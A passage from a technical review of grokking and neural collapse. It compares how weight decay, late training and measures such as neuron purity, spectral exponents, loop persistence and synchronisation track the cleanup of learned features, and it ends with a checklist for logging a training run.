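|---|---|---|
| Task | addition modulo 113 | addition and subtraction modulo 107 |
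| Share of pairs used for training | 30% | 20% to 30% |
| Training signal | correct answers | correct answers and the outputs of a teacher that had grokked modulo 113 |
| Loss | ordinary cross-entropy | cross-entropy with StableMax, plus a distillation loss |
| Examples per update | whole training set | 2,048 |
| Result without weight decay | no grokking | grokking with the teacher, none without it |

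The last row largely resolves the contradiction. Singh and colleagues' networks also did not grok within 15,000 iterations when trained on 30% of the pairs without a teacher or weight decay, so the teacher is the most likely reason for the difference. With 20% of the pairs, students generalised with or without weight decay, but did better with it.

The experiment shows that a network can generalise while its norm rises, as some of Howe's networks did when a second loss steered their features. But it doesn't show that the networks could have found the solution unaided. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they trained the teacher with weight decay. If they did, weight decay may have shaped the solution that the students copied. They report accuracy and norms but no spectra, so the students may have generalised while keeping a lot of residue.

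The amount of training data also seems to matter. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer MLP that reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition without weight decay when trained on 80% of the pairs. This fits Prieto and colleagues' explanation, because a larger training set is harder to memorise, which gives the network more time to find the general rule before its logits become too large. By contrast, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a sweep of transformers with weight decays from 0 to 2 and identifies the grokking runs as those with a weight decay of at least 1.

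### Do clean features form without decay?

A network that generalises without weight decay may not have clean features. The most direct evidence that it can is a single plot by Prieto and colleagues of the output weights of an MLP that had grokked modular addition with StableMax and no weight decay. A few frequencies dominate, much as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Prieto and colleagues call these "very superficial results" and don't report how pure the individual neurons were.

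In the equations of He and colleagues, one frequency outgrows the rest without weight decay, which also suggests that clean features can form this way. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* proves that, for any prime modulus p of at least 5, a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table can fail to settle on one frequency.

The neuron in the main proof is initially active for only one question, 0 + 0. Its output weights give the correct answer, 0, a lower score than every other answer. Gradient descent reduces this error both by correcting the output weights and by making the neuron less active. The activation reaches zero before the output weights are corrected, and after that the neuron receives no gradient.

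Its input weights are then frozen at one value for the number 0 and another value for all other numbers. Such a spike contains all frequencies equally, so ignoring the constant part, each holds 2/(p − 1) of the squared weight, or 1.8% for p = 113.

In a second construction, the neuron stays active for 0 + 0 and its weights grow forever. The loss on 0 + 0 goes to zero, while the direction of the weights settles on the same flat spectrum. This is the simplest form of logit scaling, because the neuron has memorised one answer and further training only makes the network's output more confident.

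The result is narrow in several ways:

- **One neuron.** A single neuron can't learn the addition table anyway, and it has no other neurons to share the task with.
- **Unusual starting weights.** The constructions need a neuron that responds to almost none of the p² questions. The proof shows that random starting weights have a positive probability of producing a failure, but for a large p, a start like this would be extremely rare.
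- **Limited training methods.** The proofs cover gradient flow and gradient descent on the full table with a fixed step size. They don't cover Adam, random batches or activation functions that are positive everywhere.

The counterexample also says little in favour of weight decay, which would shrink the dead neuron without changing its flat spectrum.

### Losing accuracy after a million steps

A network that has generalised without weight decay may not keep generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, using only 1,000 images from the MNIST dataset, 100 for each digit. They trained it with AdamW without weight decay for ten million steps, ten times as many as it needed to reach its best test accuracy.

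After the peak, test accuracy fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. That is well above the 10% expected by chance on ten digits, although the abstract describes it as a collapse to chance. In another run with smaller starting weights, average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62% and the average weight norm rose from 16.8 to 27.6.

Prakash and Martin tracked the collapse with two measures that need only the weights. The first is a spectral exponent, α. For each layer, they fit a power law to the largest squared singular values, which measure the strength of the weights in each direction. The number of directions with strength x falls off as x^(−α), so a smaller α means that very strong directions are more common. If the power law had no upper limit, one in a thousand of the fitted directions would be more than ten times as strong as the weakest of them for α = 4, and one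 in ten for α = 2. According to the theory behind the measure, a layer generalises best near α = 2 and has overfitted below that.

The second measure counts what they call correlation traps. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. If the shuffled matrix still has a direction much stronger than random numbers would produce, a few weights must be extremely large. By their theorem, one weight about 42 times the typical size would be enough to produce such a direction in the first layer of this network.

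| | Step 100,000 | Step 1,000,000 | Step 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | low | highest | about 50% |
| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps in the first hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps in the second hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The traps were a better warning of the collapse than α. There were none at peak accuracy, and one had appeared in the second layer just before the collapse. Prakash and Martin call α an early warning, but they also report that it dropped below 2 just after test accuracy had fallen, which would be too late to predict the collapse.

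The weight norm rose throughout training, so its rise could not distinguish learning from collapse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that two other measures were even consistent with generalisation. Weight entropy, which reflects how the sizes of the weights are spread, fell sharply, as it is thought to do when a network generalises. The network's sensitivity to deleting a tenth of its weights stayed low, which researchers also associate with generalisation.

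With a weight decay of 0.01, the same network's accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then levelled off. α also levelled off, at about 2, and the norm did not keep rising. At the learning rate used, this decay takes about 139,000 steps to halve a weight that receives no gradient. The effect would be easy to miss in a short run, but ten million steps allow 72 halvings. Three traps still appeared, two in the first layer and one in the second, so a trap isn't always followed by a collapse.

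Softmax Collapse can't explain this failure, because Prakash and Martin used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic. Adam may be the cause. It rescales small gradients, so it can keep taking fairly large steps after the network has fitted its training set. Without weight decay, nothing pulls the weights back if those steps make them drift. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent or a larger ε would test this.

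The strongest input pattern in the first layer looked like a smooth ring at peak accuracy but resembled the digit 8 by the end of training. Prakash and Martin interpret this change as memorisation of particular training images. If they are right, the network acquired new residue from memorisation long after it had generalised.

### A collapse in modular addition

Prakash and Martin saw a similar collapse in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. From their measurements, one can calculate how much of the squared weight lies at the network's three main frequencies.

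| | Before grokking | After grokking | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Embedding, share at main frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Unembedding, share at main frequencies | 28% | nearly 100% | 14% |

The features became clean and then dirtier than they had been before grokking, yet the collapsed network was still far more accurate than the early one. One reason may be that the useful signal had grown along with the residue. At the strongest frequency, the wave in the logits was about seven times as large as in the grokked network, so the share at the main frequencies alone doesn't determine accuracy.

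The transformer's average α rose from 2.0 to 3.9 as it collapsed, while the MLP's fell. The transformer's α was also close to 4 before grokking, at 4.1, so it can't be used to tell a collapsed transformer from one that hasn't generalised yet. Counting the traps could separate the two, since there were none before the collapse and almost five per layer after it.

Prakash and Martin don't state the weight decay for the transformer, so this run can't show that a lack of decay caused the collapse. The larger logits would be consistent with little or no decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar late collapse that depended on the strength of weight decay. In that paper, however, the heavy-tailed spectra formed when grokking began rather than during the collapse.

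### One route to clean features

A network can generalise without weight decay, and can probably also become dominated by a few frequencies without it, because training on the loss alone can make the useful frequencies grow. But once the residue no longer affects the loss, it can only be removed by something other than the loss.

Strong weight decay removed memorised answers after generalisation in the networks that Doshi and colleagues trained with wrong labels. These experiments provide direct evidence of such removal only for weight decay, but label noise may also remove residue, since it can lower the weight norm in some models.

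Weight decay is also not sufficient for cleanup. In Lyu and colleagues' "misgrokking" experiment, it moved a network away from a solution that worked. At the highest setting Doshi and colleagues tried, it destroyed the useful features along with the residue.

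## Neural collapse after the training error reaches zero

Researchers can recognise residue in networks trained on arithmetic and parity because they know what the finished network computes. Nobody has such a description for a network that classifies photographs, but researchers can still measure whether its internal responses to different images of the same class grow more alike. In many image classifiers, these responses keep growing more alike after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training set.

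### Image classifiers trained past zero error

The work on neural collapse began with Papyan, Han and Donoho's *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. They used SGD with cross-entropy loss for 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet. An epoch is one full pass through the training set in small batches, about 390 steps on CIFAR-10. Weight decay was 0.0001 for ImageNet and 0.0005 for the other datasets.

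They tracked the last-layer features, the list of numbers that a network passes to its final linear layer. As training went on, four things happened:

- The features of all training images in a class moved towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread out as evenly as possible.
- The weights of the final layer lined up with the class means.
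- The network's answer came to match a simple rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. When the means of C classes are evenly spread, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). Two means point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart.

Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. The largest drop was on ImageNet, where DenseNet went from 65.0% to 62.4%. The gains are weak evidence that collapse helps. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues kept the learning rate that gave the best test result in the final epoch, which favours runs that improved late. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during each run, which can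 raise accuracy by itself.

### Within-class and between-class variability

A common measure of the first change is the variability ratio

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance between a feature and its class mean. Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean. The ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) is zero if every class has collapsed to a point.

Papyan and colleagues used a slightly different formula, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C. The † marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalized matrix inverse that also works when some directions have no variation. The formula includes only the variation along directions in which the class means differ.

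The difference matters for residue. In an invented example with two classes, two images per class and two features per image, the final layer reads only the first feature.

| | Class A | Class B | Variability ratio | Papyan version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1), (1, −1) | (−1, 1), (−3, −1) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| First feature tightens | (2.1, 1), (1.9, −1) | (−1.9, 1), (−2.1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
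| Both features tighten | (2.1, 0.1), (1.9, −0.1) | (−1.9, 0.1), (−2.1, −0.1) | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Start, with everything ten times larger | (30, 10), (10, −10) | (−10, 10), (−30, −10) | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so Tr(Σ_B) is 4. Every feature vector differs from its class mean by 1 in each coordinate, so Tr(Σ_W) is 2 and the ratio is 0.5.

Between the second and third rows, only the second feature changes. The final layer doesn't use it, so the outputs and the loss stay exactly the same. The variability ratio falls fiftyfold, while the Papyan version doesn't change. The plain ratio is therefore better for detecting cleanup that doesn't affect the loss. The last row shows that neither version responds to logit scaling, which can lower the cross-entropy for a long time without improving any feature.

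### Zero error with a falling loss

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the training error reaches zero, because the network becomes more confident in its right answers. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training and state that training still pushes the loss towards zero during it. Their experiments therefore show features converging after training accuracy has saturated, but not while the loss is flat. The terminal phase also isn't a plateau in the sense used for grokking, since most of these networks already did well on test images when it began.

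Zero error doesn't guarantee collapse within a reasonable time either. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, describes a run with cross-entropy and Adam that had 100% training accuracy from epoch 10, but its variability ratio never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs. The learning rate shrank on a fixed schedule, so the run may have stalled partly because its steps had become tiny. Rupa got the ratio below 0.01 by training with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switching to squared error.

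### Weight decay when features are free

Most of the theory of neural collapse uses a simplified model. It keeps the network's final layer but replaces all the earlier layers with a separate feature vector for each training image, which the optimiser can change freely. A penalty on the size of these vectors stands in for weight decay in the missing layers. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, from 2020, is an early paper on this model.

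With W fixed, each image of class y then has to minimise

loss(Wh, y) + (λ/2)·|h|²

The formula depends on an image only through its class. For cross-entropy and squared error, it has exactly one minimum, because the loss is convex in h and the penalty is strictly convex. All images of a class must therefore end up with the same h, which is the collapse to class means.

Without the penalty, this argument fails because any part of h that W maps to zero could keep its initial value, like the second feature in the table. Cross-entropy would also have no minimum at finite W and h. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that weight decay on both W and the features makes the minimum finite, and that only the collapsed arrangement minimises the penalised loss.

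The model's weakness is that it lets each image's features vary independently. In a real network, the same earlier weights produce the features of every image, so changing the features of one blurred cat image also affects those of other images. The model shows that collapse minimizes the training objective for a network flexible enough to produce it. Whether a given network can produce it depends on the data, and *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) studies when shallow networks can.

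### A proof for networks trained from start to finish

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) gave the first proof that the variability ratio goes to zero when gradient descent trains all the layers. Its argument comes close to explaining feature cleanup.

Suppose that the network ends with two linear layers, W₁ followed by W₂. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the loss changes W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ by exactly the same amount. It therefore cancels out of their difference D, as it did in the three-weight model:

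D′ = −2λD

So D shrinks as exp(−2λt) regardless of the loss. For λ = 0.001, it halves about every 350 time units. When D is zero, the two layers are balanced, so the output of W₁ lies only in directions that W₂ acts on, and the two layers have matching strength in each direction.

Once the network fits its labels, two images of the same class have nearly the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that W₂ maps to zero. In a balanced network, W₁ produces no output in those directions, so the difference must disappear and the features of each class collapse. This is the step from the second row of the table to the third.

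In the first phase of the proof, the network fits the data in a time of order log(1/λ). In the second, its layers become balanced in a time of order 1/λ. Boursier and colleagues found the same two timescales for the slow drift they studied.

The assumptions are demanding. The loss must be squared error, so the result doesn't cover the cross-entropy networks of Papyan and colleagues. The activation function must be smooth, and the first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The network must also end with at least two linear layers and start from suitably chosen weights. To show that the class means spread out evenly and align with the final weights, Jacot and colleagues need further conditions, such as a solution close to the global minimum of the penalised loss.

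Their experiments used ordinary ReLU networks with extra linear layers at the end. In a nine-layer network trained on MNIST, the imbalance between the linear layers fell exponentially and then levelled off. It fell again after they lowered the learning rate, so they attribute the levelling-off to large steps. The ReLU layers stayed much less balanced.

Rupa also found that weight decay affects when collapse happens, and that too little or too much prevents it. With Adam, the upper limit was around 0.0005. For a given type of network and dataset, the average length of the feature vectors at collapse was nearly the same across depths, widths and strengths of decay. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to that value. The average length is a useful marker of collapse, but it gives poor early warning because it changes at the same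 time.

### Collapse and the grokking step

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect this slow phase to grokking. They trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST with AdamW, using five seeds for each strength of weight decay. The starting weights were eight times the usual size to delay generalisation. They measured the within-class variance of the training features, divided by the square of the largest feature length.

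The variance fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted its training set. This held for every weight decay value tested. Stronger decay made both changes happen earlier and narrowed the gap between fitting and generalising.

Their theorem builds on the proof by Jacot and colleagues. For learning rate η, the training loss is small after about (1/η)·log(1/ε₁) steps, and the within-class variance is small after about (1/(λη))·log(1/ε₂) steps, where ε₁ and ε₂ set how small. Only the time for the variance depends on λ. In their main run, η was 0.001 and λ was 0.01, so 1/(λη) is 100,000 steps. At step 100,000 the training features had collapsed and test accuracy was 88%, so the order of magnitude fits. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the time to collapse, so it doesn't prove that there must be a delay.

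To get from collapse to accuracy, Sakamoto and Sato prove a bound on the test error. For two classes, the chance of mistaking one for the other is at most

V / (V + m²)

where m is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary and V is the within-class variance over all possible images. If V equals m², the bound is 50%. If V is a ninth of m², it is 10%.

The weak point is that V refers to all images, while researchers measure collapse on the training set. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the two variances approach each other as the number of training images grows, but their bound on the gap also depends on the size of the weights and may be loose. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training set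 coincided with worse test performance.

The timing is less clear-cut in modular arithmetic, where a class is the set of all questions with the same answer. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps with a weight decay of 1. The clusters tightened sharply when the network generalised, but they had already begun to tighten while it was memorising. The paper also used a different measure, which divides by the distances between class means and so can fall simply because the means move apart.

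Han and colleagues also tested whether collapse is necessary for generalisation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose clusters. The clusters became steadily looser, and test accuracy was as good as in ordinary training. So at least on this task, a network can generalise without collapsing. The experiment doesn't settle whether collapse helps a network that has already memorised its data, because this network had no delay between memorising and generalising.

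Conflicting results about optimisers also remain unresolved. Rupa cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that AdamW's separate decay step prevents neural collapse, but Sakamoto and Sato saw their measure fall with AdamW. Both could be right if the variance becomes small under AdamW but never reaches zero.

### Overtrained mice

A similar pattern may exist in animals. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Do Mice Grok?*, reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to tell one target odour from hundreds of others. The mice mastered the task in about eight days. Over 18 more days of training, their behaviour barely changed, but a simple classifier got better at identifying the odour's class from neural activity in the piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smell.

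The data are noisy. Each session covered only about 20 neurons, and in one of the four mice the responses to target and non-target odours ended up slightly less distinct by one measure. Kumar and colleagues call their findings suggestive.

Their network model had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and they trained it with plain gradient descent on cross-entropy. They don't mention weight decay for this model, and they say they trained a second, more brain-like model without it. After the training loss levelled off at a low value, the main model still learned to reject difficult odours that it had never seen. Logit scaling alone can't explain this, because it doesn't change any answers. The late improvement disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every example has a sufficient margin. The small remaining cross-entropy gradient therefore drove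 the late learning in this model, so the result is not an example of cleanup by weight decay.

### Tight clusters and clean neurons

Neural collapse describes how whole feature vectors are arranged, while neuron cleanup concerns what each neuron responds to, and a network can have either without the other.

Rotating all the feature vectors by the same angle doesn't change the distances between them, so the variability ratio stays the same. If the collapsed features in the table are rotated by 45°, the class means move from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, −1.41). Both neurons now respond to a mixture of the class and the stray direction, but the ratio is still 0.005. With ten evenly spread classes, full collapse gives the features an effective rank of nine around their mean, but those nine directions need not line up with individual neurons.

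Clean neurons can also fail to collapse. For example, a ReLU neuron for addition modulo 113 might have the pure wave cos(2πj/113) as its input weights. It would output 2 for 0 + 0 but only 0.03 for 28 + 85, although both sums equal 0 modulo 113. Its spectrum contains a single frequency, but its activation varies about as much within a class as it can. Later weights have to combine many such neurons to cancel the variation.

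Collapse can also remove detail that would be useful for other tasks. A network trained only to separate animals from vehicles doesn't need to distinguish cats from dogs, and Han and colleagues point out that nobody can recover such distinctions from fully collapsed features. Losing them doesn't matter for the original task, but it does for someone who wants to reuse the features to recognise breeds. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports cases where stronger collapse made features worse for a new task.

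## Comparing the measures of cleanup

Within-class variability and neuron purity can level off at different times, as can most other pairs of measures. Researchers have also tracked grokking by measuring how far the whole network can be compressed, what shape its representations have, or how its neurons relate to one another, none of which describes a single neuron or weight.

### How small a file the weights fit into

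A network that has learned a rule should take fewer bits to describe than one that has memorised a table. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, turn this idea into a measurement with four steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix with an approximation built from fewer directions, if that saves space.
2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
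3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress the result with an ordinary file compression program.

A search repeats these steps with different settings, and the size of the smallest file that passes the check measures the network's complexity. Compressing the raw weights reveals almost nothing about complexity, because random leftovers from initialisation and training take up most of the file.

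DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four arithmetic operations modulo 113. In regularised networks, complexity rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. However, for the regularised networks in the main plots, the researchers combined weight decay with a penalty on high effective rank and added noise to the weights, which makes them easier to round. They therefore partly trained these networks to score well on the complexity measure.

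The measurement also has to be fairly precise. Without the low-rank step, the estimates were about twice as large and showed no clear rise and fall on addition and subtraction in networks that had only weight decay.

The method also discards small residue before it measures anything, which is a problem for studying feature cleanup. With Δ = 0.5, the weights 0.98, 0.03, −1.02 and −0.04 become 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the file is the same size whether the stray weights are around 0.03 or around 0.003. The main runs also used a loose tolerance, ε = 1, which lets a network with near-zero loss pass the check even if its typical probability for the right answer drops to 37%. The complexity curve can therefore be flat on the joint plateau while residue is still shrinking.

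### Loops and dimensions

Modular addition networks tend to arrange numbers on circles, and Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) look for these circles directly in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. They treat the embedding as a cloud of points, one for each number, and apply persistent homology, a method for finding holes in the cloud. The method links every pair of points closer than a distance r, as r gradually increases. A loop appears when the links first close into a ring, and disappears when they are long enough to fill the middle. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two values of r.

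For four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at r = 1.41 and disappears at r = 2, so its persistence is 0.59. For 113 points, it appears at 0.06 and disappears at 1.74, for a persistence of about 1.7. Randomly scattered points mostly produce loops that disappear soon after they form.

In transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the largest persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. Tang and colleagues rescale the points, so these numbers aren't comparable with those in the example. The topological measures changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did in transformers, and with almost no lag in MLPs. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the transformer lag spans only about two of them.

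The rise seems specific to generalisation. When Tang and colleagues shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the transformers failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between persistence and test accuracy largely disappeared.

But persistence is useful only if the task has a suitable shape. No dominant loop formed on MNIST, as one would expect, since classifying handwritten digits doesn't require a circular representation. The result also depends on how persistence is summarized. In the third hidden layer of an MLP trained on arithmetic modulo 149, the largest persistence rose while the sum over all loops fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10.

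Tang and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. Their estimator compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/d. The second neighbour is typically about 4% further away than the first if d = 25, and 22% further if d = 5. In the transformers' hidden states, the dimension rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation, then dropped to about 5 at grokking.

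Truong describes different timing in a 2022 study by Brown and colleagues. In their slower runs on modular division, the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations rose just as generalisation began, then fell below its earlier level. A measurement at the grokking step could therefore have coincided with a peak.

### Cooperation and agreement between neurons

A group of neurons can carry information that none of its members carries alone, which is called synergy. If the neurons repeat the same information, they are redundant. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measure the balance between the two with a quantity called O-information. For n variables Z₁, …, Z_n it is

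Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σ_j [ H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j) ]

where H is the entropy. Three copies of the same coin toss have Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1 bit, and a positive value means that redundancy dominates. Now take two independent tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of these determine the remaining one, and Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 bit, so synergy dominates.

Clauw and colleagues trained networks of 250 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97. They grouped neurons with similar activations into ten clusters and calculated Ω for every combination of clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

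With a weight decay of 2, synergy started low, peaked before the network generalised, and then fell while redundancy and test accuracy rose. After the test loss had converged, synergy and redundancy changed very little. Clauw and colleagues attribute these last changes to compression but didn't investigate them.

I wouldn't be right to read the small changes as proof that the features had settled.

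Averaging 250 neurons into ten clusters hides most of what happens inside individual neurons. The entropy estimates also rely on a Gaussian copula, which uses only the correlations between pairs of variables, so it would give Ω = 0 for the two-coin example, where no pair is correlated. A neuron could lose a stray frequency without visible effect on either curve.

Synchronisation measures whether neurons agree on a frequency. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, averages each neuron's activation over all questions with the same answer. The strongest frequency in the resulting profile counts as the neuron's vote. With R frequencies to choose from, the score is

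(largest share of votes − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

If 60% of neurons vote for the same one of 56 frequencies, the score is 0.59.

An earlier version of the paper reported that synchronisation on modular addition settled 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, a figure that Truong cites. Sivasankar has since withdrawn the claims that synchronisation causes or predicts grokking, because the significance test was faulty and the experiment behind the causal claim never changed synchronisation.

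The current version studies multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, where synchronisation came on average 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps before grokking. Even this lead is not very informative, because anything that changes while a network memorises will come before grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked, across multiplication and six other tasks, the network fitted its training set before it grokked, with a longer average lead than synchronisation had. Within a task, the synchronisation step was only weakly correlated with the grokking step (pooled correlation 0.18).

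A network can also be synchronised without being clean. If every neuron had 40% of its power at frequency 3 and the rest scattered, the network would score 1 for synchronisation. The networks of He and colleagues would score close to zero, even though their neurons each had a single frequency, because those neurons were spread over all 11 frequencies.

### What each measure needs and when it moves

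In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the grokking step unless the entry names another event.

| Measure | What it needs | When it moves | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | finished solution | falls during the training plateau | on parity matching, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss |
| Excluded loss | finished solution | rises during the training plateau | levels off while test loss is still falling |
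| Fourier Gini coefficient | weights alone | rises slowly before, fastest as test loss drops | includes frequencies that later layers ignore |
| Neuron purity | weights, and the kind of pattern to expect | rises mostly as test loss drops | a useful square wave scores below 1 |
| Effective rank of the embedding | weights alone | falls from before to 10,000 or more steps after | also falls when strong directions grow |
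| Weight norm | weights alone | usually falls between training fit and grokking | networks with equal norms can have different features |
| Spectral exponent | weights alone | falls until test accuracy peaks | moved in opposite directions in two late collapses |
| Within-class variability | activations and labels | can start to fall during memorisation, continues after zero training error | a network generalised equally well with loose clusters |
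| Compressed size | weights and training loss | peaks at memorisation, falls with generalisation | discards small residue |
| Loop persistence | weights or activations | rises with test accuracy or about 1,000 steps later | no clear loop on MNIST |
| Intrinsic dimension | activations | falls at grokking, or peaks there first | one reading may catch the peak |
| Synergy | activations | peaks before, changes little after test loss converges | averages over clusters of neurons |
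| Synchronisation | activations and the task's symmetry | on average 400 to 2,000 steps before, on multiplication | close to zero for clean neurons with evenly spread frequencies |
| Response to short changes in weight decay | repeated runs from saved states | becomes orderly late in the training plateau | features had not measurably improved by then |

The measures that need only weights are the easiest to log, but they are also the hardest to connect to a particular feature.

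### Why the measures disagree

Of the three measures, only purity tracks the cleanup. When a neuron loses a weak stray frequency, its purity rises, while its norm barely falls and its contribution to the synchronisation score stays the same. The norm and the synchronisation score are still accurate, but they measure other properties.

A measure of cleanup can also depend on how the numbers are ordered. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is replaced by an exponent. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. A network's answers may form a smooth wave in this order but look scrambled in the usual one. Sivasankar calculated synchronisation from the same activations in both orders, and counted it only once the score had stayed above 0.5 for 500 steps.

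| Modulus | Exponent order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before grokking | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |
| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after |

These averages include only the runs that reached the threshold, and some runs never reached it in the usual order. The fixed threshold exaggerates the gap, because untrained networks already score higher in the exponent order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in both orders, the exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for every modulus. Someone who looked only at the usual order would conclude that the neurons organise after generalisation.

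Layers also change on different schedules. In the MNIST network that Prakash and Martin trained without weight decay, the spectral exponent at step 100,000 was 2.9 in the second hidden layer but still 5.0 in the first, so the average of 4.0 describes neither layer. In one of Truong's transformer settings, the rank of the neuron layer's output weights at grokking was up to 3.6 times its final value, while the embedding's rank was typically 1.34 times its final value.

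Some of the disagreement comes from how papers define a lag. Tang and colleagues look for the delay at which changes in two curves match best, while Truong waits until 90% of the fall in rank is complete. Suppose a measure starts to decay exponentially at the grokking step and halves every 5,000 steps. It changes fastest right at grokking, so a method based on the fastest change gives a lag of about zero, while the 90% rule gives about 16,600 steps. A topological lag of 1,000 steps and a rank lag of 18,000 therefore don't show that two separate events took place, and Truong presents two events only as a hypothesis. None of these studies measured both lags on the same runs.

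Step counts aren't directly comparable across papers either. At the settings of Tang and colleagues, weight decay alone removes about 26% of a weight in 1,000 steps, assuming PyTorch's convention. At Sivasankar's settings, it removes 63%. Multiplying a lag in steps by the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient makes it easier to compare across papers, though it doesn't correct for differences in the gradients.

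### A check for a training run

The procedure below tests whether a chosen feature kept changing after the loss flattened, and whether it then settled. It extends Truong's rules for effective rank to other measures.

1. **Choose a measure tied to the feature.** For modular addition, log each neuron's squared input weight outside its strongest frequency, as a share of its total. For parity with distractors, log the share of squared weight on the distractors. Fix the thresholds before looking at the results.
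2. **Find the starting level.** Calculate the measure on several untrained networks, since random numbers can be a poor substitute. On one of Sivasankar's tasks, the 95th percentile of the synchronisation score was 0.40 for untrained networks but only 0.08 for random profiles.
3. **Log past the joint plateau.** Record the measure with training loss, test loss and test accuracy at the same steps. Save checkpoints often enough that the lag spans many of them.
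4. **Separate the runs that did not generalise.** Leave them out of the average lag, but report how many there were and plot them as a comparison. If the measure falls just as far in those runs, it is probably tracking weight decay rather than the formation of the general solution.
5. **Confirm that the floor is stable.** Compare the average over the last tenth of training with the average over the tenth before it. Then train at least one run for twice as long.
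6. **Repeat over seeds.** Show each run separately as well as the median, and don't infer a trend from a handful of settings.

Here is an invented run that grokked at step 10,000, with test loss flat from step 15,000.

| Step | Average share of squared weight outside the strongest frequency |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 5.0% |
| 60,000 | 4.8% |
| 80,000 | 4.7% |

Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the share fell by 7 percentage points while both losses were flat, so this cleanup happened on the joint plateau. Stopping the run at step 20,000 would have overstated the final residue by a factor of about 2.6. Over the last 20,000 steps, the share changed by 0.1 points, or 0.4% of its total fall since grokking. This is within a tolerance of, say, 2%, so the share counts as having reached its floor.

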